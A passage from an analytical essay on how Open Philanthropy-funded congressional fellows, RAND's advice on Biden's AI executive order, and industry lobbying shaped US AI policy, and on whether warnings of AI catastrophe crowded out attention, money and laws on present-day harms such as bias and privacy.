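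The effect of a license depends largely on where the threshold is. Suppose that compliance costs $10 million a year and the license applies only to companies that spend over $100 million a year on their models. A company that spends $2 billion would pay 0.5% of its budget, while one that spends $50 million would pay nothing, as Levine argued. But if the smaller company raised its budget to $110 million to compete at the frontier, it would pay 9%. Levine is therefore right about companies that stay small, and Raji is right about those that try to catch up. Without any threshold, the small company would pay 20% from the start, and Levine's argument would fail.

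The financial motive that Raji suspected is harder to establish, because support for licensing doesn't show why a funder backed it. A funder could support the same bill to protect Anthropic, or because it sincerely feared AI catastrophe and wanted the strictest rules for the most powerful models.

### RAND and President Biden's order

Bordelon followed up in December 2023 with an article on RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30. He reported that a senior information scientist and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. That section required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about training and safety tests.

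RAND did not deny taking part. According to the Examiner, Matheny, by then RAND's president, had told staff at an internal meeting that its analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". A spokesman later described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes another defense, that RAND exists to research important subjects and share its findings.

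In December 2023 the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was responsible under the order for working out how to test AI models. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reports that the committee was concerned about how research from groups like RAND might affect the agency's work. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded documents from Matheny in a letter. He noted that Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, had made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, and claimed that all six were in the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

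Cruz's letter is openly partisan and wrong in places. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also attacked RAND for researching online misinformation, a present-day harm, so his complaint was partly that RAND cared too much about such harms. But his comparison with Alstott's testimony is worth taking seriously. Matching recommendations are weak evidence on their own, since the White House could have read the testimony or had the same ideas, but they are stronger evidence here because RAND acknowledged advising on the text.

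RAND's influence on the order is therefore well supported, but the influence of Open Philanthropy's money is less clear. About two-thirds of what it gave RAND in 2023 came in October, the month the order was signed, so that money probably paid for little of the drafting. The smaller gift from April could have helped. RAND might also have been consulted without these gifts, since it is a large institution that had advised governments long before them.

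### Fellows paid by technology companies, and the British case

Like Open Philanthropy, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) was an outside source of AI staff. *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a note from the law firm Akin Gump, describes six fellows whom the AAAS placed in the Senate that year. Their past employers included Microsoft, Meta and Google. Five went to senators' offices and one to the Banking Committee.

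Politico later reported who paid for them. According to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, AAAS said that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the program's operating funds. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals supplied the rest. Stretton's objection applies more to this program than to Horizon, because the companies themselves helped pay people who could advise on laws about their products.

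Heinrich and Rounds each had a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow, and the two fellowship programs had different donors. Attributing a decision in either office to Open Philanthropy's money therefore also requires ruling out the AAAS fellow's influence.

In September 2023, a month before Bordelon's first article, Politico raised similar concerns about Britain. Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* examined the influence on the prime minister of people worried about AI catastrophe. The 1970 American law played no part in the British case, so salaries for congressional staff were at most one route by which such ideas reached governments.

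### Did the fellows change any bills?

Bordelon documented who paid the fellows and where they worked, which does not by itself show that they changed legislation. Lazzaro goes further and writes that the fellows are "directly influencing AI policy", but her evidence is their placements, their former employers and the committees' responsibilities. She does not identify any clause that a fellow wrote or any vote that a fellow changed.

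Two years later, the Examiner found in Horizon's own profiles a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who had worked on "supporting export controls", and another at the Commerce Department who had studied whether such controls could reduce risks from AI and biology combined. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles show that fellows do real policy work, sometimes on policies that many effective altruists favor.

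The Examiner also looked at Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the act, so the fellow's role, if any, is unclear. Many national security conservatives want tight controls on chips for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, so Banks might have introduced the same bill without a fellow.

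The same difficulty affects the 2023 placements. Senators who lead on AI are the most likely to want a free AI specialist, so fellows would probably be in those offices even if they had no influence. Drafts, emails, testimony from colleagues or a comparison with similar offices that had no fellow would be better evidence. The fellows also disagree among themselves. According to the Examiner, some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation of it.

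Still, the fellows probably had some influence. Horizon recruits them because it believes that expert staff improve policy, and offices accept them because they want advice. A fellow who prepares a senator for a hearing can affect which questions get asked without working on a bill, and there is usually little record of that kind of influence.

### Horizon and AI staffing in 2026

Horizon has grown well beyond the program Bordelon described. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated charity evaluation, reports more than 50 placements, and by July 2026 Horizon had over 100 fellows and alumni. Horizon says more than 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. For the class that starts in 2027, base pay is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for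 a new senior grade.

Horizon's hosts include many Republicans. By the Examiner's count in late 2025, it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertises an event that Horizon ran with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with its own fellowship for conservatives. Opportunity Desk reports that Horizon also began recruiting experienced specialists in 2026 for urgent work on AI security in the executive branch. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration attacking effective altruism that same year for promoting AI "doom".

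Other programs also place fellows in Congress. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces 15 technologists for 2026, who will advise on data privacy and energy as well as AI. TechCongress had placed 123 fellows by mid-2025, about a quarter of whom (30) became full-time congressional staff. That rate can't be compared directly with Horizon's 90%, which also counts jobs in agencies and elsewhere in policy.

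Congress still has few AI specialists of its own. In *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, Irwin (2026) reported in October 2026 that no House member appeared to employ a personal aide who worked only on AI. Most aides who handle AI also cover several other subjects and rely on committee staff for technical knowledge. Moran, a Texas Republican who has proposed making AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, sits on none of the committees most important for AI bills. He is recruiting a fellow himself to work on AI alongside his regular legislative aide in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

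## Whether other AI harms lost attention, money or laws

Because so few people in Congress work on AI, a handful of advisers can affect which of its dangers lawmakers hear about. Open Philanthropy's critics feared crowding out, in which one concern takes attention, money or legislative time that another would otherwise have had. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave Bordelon the best reason for that fear. He argued that Congress has little patience for technology, and described a sense that "we get one shot" before it moves on. If lawmakers spend that time on licensing future models, people harmed by biased software may wait years for Congress to address the problem.

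Deborah Raji thought civil rights groups would lose the competition for that time to a network that had far more money and was "so organized". In late September 2023, a loose alliance including the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Algorithmic Justice League held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji had access herself, having attended the Senate's AI Insight Forum that month, but so did at least two Horizon fellows, from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices.

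This argument can hold even if everyone is sincere, as long as attention is limited and one side is better at getting it. The warnings did reach some lawmakers. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from RAND's Jeff Alstott and others in September 2023 "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. Total attention to AI may also grow. A senator frightened by testimony about AI and biological weapons might hold more hearings on AI, including some on bias, and fewer on other subjects. Both accounts are plausible, so the dispute depends on what happened to public concern, attention, money and laws.

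### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people worry less about present-day harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI catastrophe, one about present-day harms and one about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

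Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed ratings of present-day harms. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they tested many hypotheses.

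| Rating of present-day harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, whereas crowding out would produce decreases, but only one is statistically significant. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The drop could be real, since bias may seem smaller to someone who has just read about extinction, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The same headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 on the five-point scales, but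 participants still rated present-day harms as more likely than catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi call these results mixed, but the article's title is more definite. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Opinion may also have changed since 2024. Forlini cites a 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

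A survey of the public also can't show what legislators or funders did. Participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. Senators and foundations also don't have to follow public opinion. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people indifferent to bias, but they provide little evidence for or against Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress.

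Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent skeptic of AI hype, made a similar distinction when the study came out. He said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He treated the effect on political coalitions as a separate question, but thought the evidence there was also against crowding out. He thought people working on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, despite their reluctance to work together.

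### Attention in 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to those worried about catastrophe, looked for signs that concern about extinction was crowding out other AI harms. Interest in extinction risk from AI had jumped that spring after GPT-4's release and several public warnings, so he could compare the periods before and after. He examined new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and drew a parallel with environmentalism.

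Searches for other AI concerns mostly rose. Interest in "AI ethics" was 1.0 standard deviations higher after the warnings than in the months before, interest in copyright was 1.3 higher and interest in algorithmic bias 0.5. Because AI of every kind was in the news, Grunewald also estimated the effect of interest in extinction separately from that of interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation in extinction searches went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in those for copyright.

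Grunewald found no crowding out, and the only possible exception he named was copyright. His figures also show a fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics", with a 95% interval from −0.24 to −0.02. Both effects are small, and the estimates assume that nothing except general interest in AI drove both kinds of search. Grunewald accepted that this assumption was unrealistic and called the evidence weak.

Critics of the extinction warnings, including Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023. Perhaps the warnings created an audience for people who disputed them. But follower counts and searches measure the public's attention, not lawmakers', and they don't show what would have happened without the warnings.

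Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation. Grunewald counted the summit as some evidence that catastrophic risk had crowded out other AI harms, but gave it less weight than he gave to new policy.

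He also came to think the question was unimportant, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would have nothing left to argue about. That may be true of the priorities, but a civil rights group still needs to know whether its funding is disappearing.

### Money

Grunewald found no sign that work on other AI harms had lost funding. The Ford and MacArthur foundations were major funders of three groups he looked at: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their grants to the three totaled $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023. Raji was right about the imbalance in funding, though, as the 2023 total is smaller than the $5.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in a single grant that April.

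Other foundations have since promised much more. In November 2023, ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, announced over $200 million for AI work in the public interest, without saying when they would spend it. In October 2025, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network announced Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that pledged $500 million over five years. Its subjects include democracy, education, work and culture, so only part of the money is likely to go to problems such as bias and privacy.

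The Humanity AI pledge averages $100 million a year, while Coefficient Giving committed more than three times that much to AI in 2025 and far more in 2026. Funding for other concerns has therefore grown, but it has fallen further behind Coefficient Giving's AI funding.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) presents this kind of imbalance as a sign of how fears about superintelligence shape priorities, citing $336 million from Open Philanthropy for research on AI safety and alignment. But a large grant for one cause takes money from another only if the other would have received it. Moskovitz and Tuna have mainly funded causes such as global health and scientific research, so their AI grants, if they displaced anything, probably took money from malaria programs rather than the Algorithmic Justice League.

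Funding for catastrophic risk can also crowd out other AI harms indirectly, in ways a foundation's accounts would not show. A graduate who might have audited hiring software may take a fellowship on catastrophic risk because it is available and pays well. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes one interviewee who called funding for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". More than half a dozen skeptical researchers told Politico that the resulting network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. Such indirect effects are more plausible than a direct transfer of grants, but testimony from skeptics can't show how large they were.

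### Laws

RAND advised on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which set rules for the most powerful models but also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job loss. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that stressing hypothetical dangers diverts resources and "legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending both the rules for powerful models and the measures on other harms.

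Most state AI measures do not address catastrophic risk. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025. Only California and New York passed laws that year aimed at the safety practices of the largest "frontier" developers, which build the most powerful models. This count exaggerates the contrast because a measure that sets up a study committee counts as much as one that imposes duties on a whole industry. The table compares some of the more substantial laws.

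| Law | Passed | Subject | A main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | 2024 | Hiring | Employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate |
| Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act | 2024 | Privacy | People can question the results of automated profiling |
| Take It Down Act (federal) | 2025 | Deepfakes | Platforms must remove intimate images, real or fake, within 48 hours of a victim's request |
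| California SB 243 | 2025 | Chatbots | Companion chatbots need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Frontier models | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Frontier models | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Frontier models | Large developers need yearly independent audits from 2028 |

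Illinois passed its hiring law two years before its frontier law, and California enacted SB 243 within weeks of SB 53. Passing one AI law did not stop either legislature from passing another. Congress also acted first on a present-day harm, sexual deepfakes, through the Take It Down Act. In early 2026 members of both parties were pushing for the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such images sue. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes Paris Hilton speaking about her own experience in support of that effort, while Elon Musk's Grok chatbot was under scrutiny for producing sexualized images.

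Bills on frontier AI were still pending. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) listed seven federal AI proposals in November, from incident reporting to a ban on superintelligence, and thought a bipartisan safety bill might pass in the next session. Venkatasubramanian's fear that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest has not come true.

These laws address only some of the harms Raji named, which were bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. The Take It Down Act does nothing about biased decisions or copyright. It is also unusually easy to agree on sexual deepfakes, since hardly anyone defends them. Rules on discrimination have met more resistance. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect, after technology companies objected.

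### How industry gained the upper hand

Companies also fought rules meant to prevent AI catastrophes. In 2024, Politico reported on a loose lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its lobbyists presented AI as more of a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and argued that strict safety rules would let China overtake America in AI.

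Some important lawmakers changed their tone. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out. Later, as a leader of the House AI task force, he told Politico that he would need to know exactly what threat or harm a law on frontier models was meant to stop. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, called licensing "the wrong path". Lobbyists found Congress receptive. Craig Albright of the Software Alliance, a trade group, said in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that they were "pushing on an open door".

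The shift offers a rough test of whether fear of catastrophe crowded out other AI harms. If that fear had been taking up Congress's time, Congress should have had more time for laws on other harms once it declined. Congress passed the Take It Down Act the following year, but the act did little about bias or copyright, so something else was probably holding back laws on those issues.

If other AI harms lost laws, industry pressure is a plausible cause. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 1,332 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2022 (11% of all federal lobbyists) and 3,570 in 2025 (26%). Many also work on other subjects, and they don't all want the same thing, but they far outnumber Horizon's hundred or so fellows and alumni. According to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million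 in 2025. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, complained to Quartz that technology companies "flood the zone with money", as they had done over social media.

The companies now spend heavily on elections as well. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political group with large donations from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had $125 million. It opposed Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-sponsored a state AI safety bill. Meta was backing other groups with $65 million and Anthropic with $20 million. Some technology companies have spent a great deal to defeat rules that resulted from talk of catastrophe, although the critics of 2023 had feared that such talk would spare the companies from stricter rules.

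### Different accusations in 2026

The Trump administration began attacking effective altruism in September 2026, after leading figures in AI called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation, and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

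The Trump administration objects to effective altruists wanting to restrain technology companies at all, and its main argument is that safety rules would let China get ahead. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had almost the opposite complaint in 2023, when they wanted Congress to restrain the companies sooner and thought effective altruists were steering it toward the wrong harms.

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. He wants humanists to lead instead. His criticism is closer to Tim Stretton's complaint about conflicts of interest than to Raji's about priorities. Williams takes the danger from AI seriously and fears that effective altruists will fail to stop it.

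Concern about those ties may affect legislation. ethanelasky heard in private conversations that draft language might bar organizations funded by donors with ties to AI companies from becoming government-licensed AI evaluators. Such a rule could exclude any group that Coefficient Giving supports, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The drafts aren't public, so it is hard to judge how likely the rule is.

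Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) comes closer to an argument about crowding out. It accuses the movement of promising to help distant strangers but increasingly giving its money to other effective altruists. But in that account the distant strangers lose out, not specifically the people harmed by today's AI.

Some critics still make a cruder version of the older accusation, that AI companies warn of extinction to distract people from nearer harms. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects this because many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings also take up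 time, so they could still crowd out other concerns.

### Where the two agendas overlap

Effective altruists have moved toward some subjects that civil rights groups already worked on. 80,000 Hours includes surveillance and persuasion in its concern about AI-enabled power grabs. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill urges the movement to look beyond traditional AI safety to the concentration of power, AI persuasion and "epistemic disruption", meaning damage to people's ability to work out what is true. That last concern is close to what others call misinformation.

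A limit on police use of face recognition could therefore appeal to both sides. A civil liberties group might support it to prevent wrongful arrests this year, while an effective altruist might support it to make a future dictatorship harder to establish. They could still disagree over details, because a rule that stopped wrongful arrests but did not cover intelligence agencies would serve the first aim much better than the second. Biased hiring and copyright have no such obvious link to catastrophe.

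The two sides may also defend state laws together. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, one of the federal proposals on ethanelasky's list, would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law could threaten both Illinois's ban on discriminatory hiring software and its audits of frontier developers.
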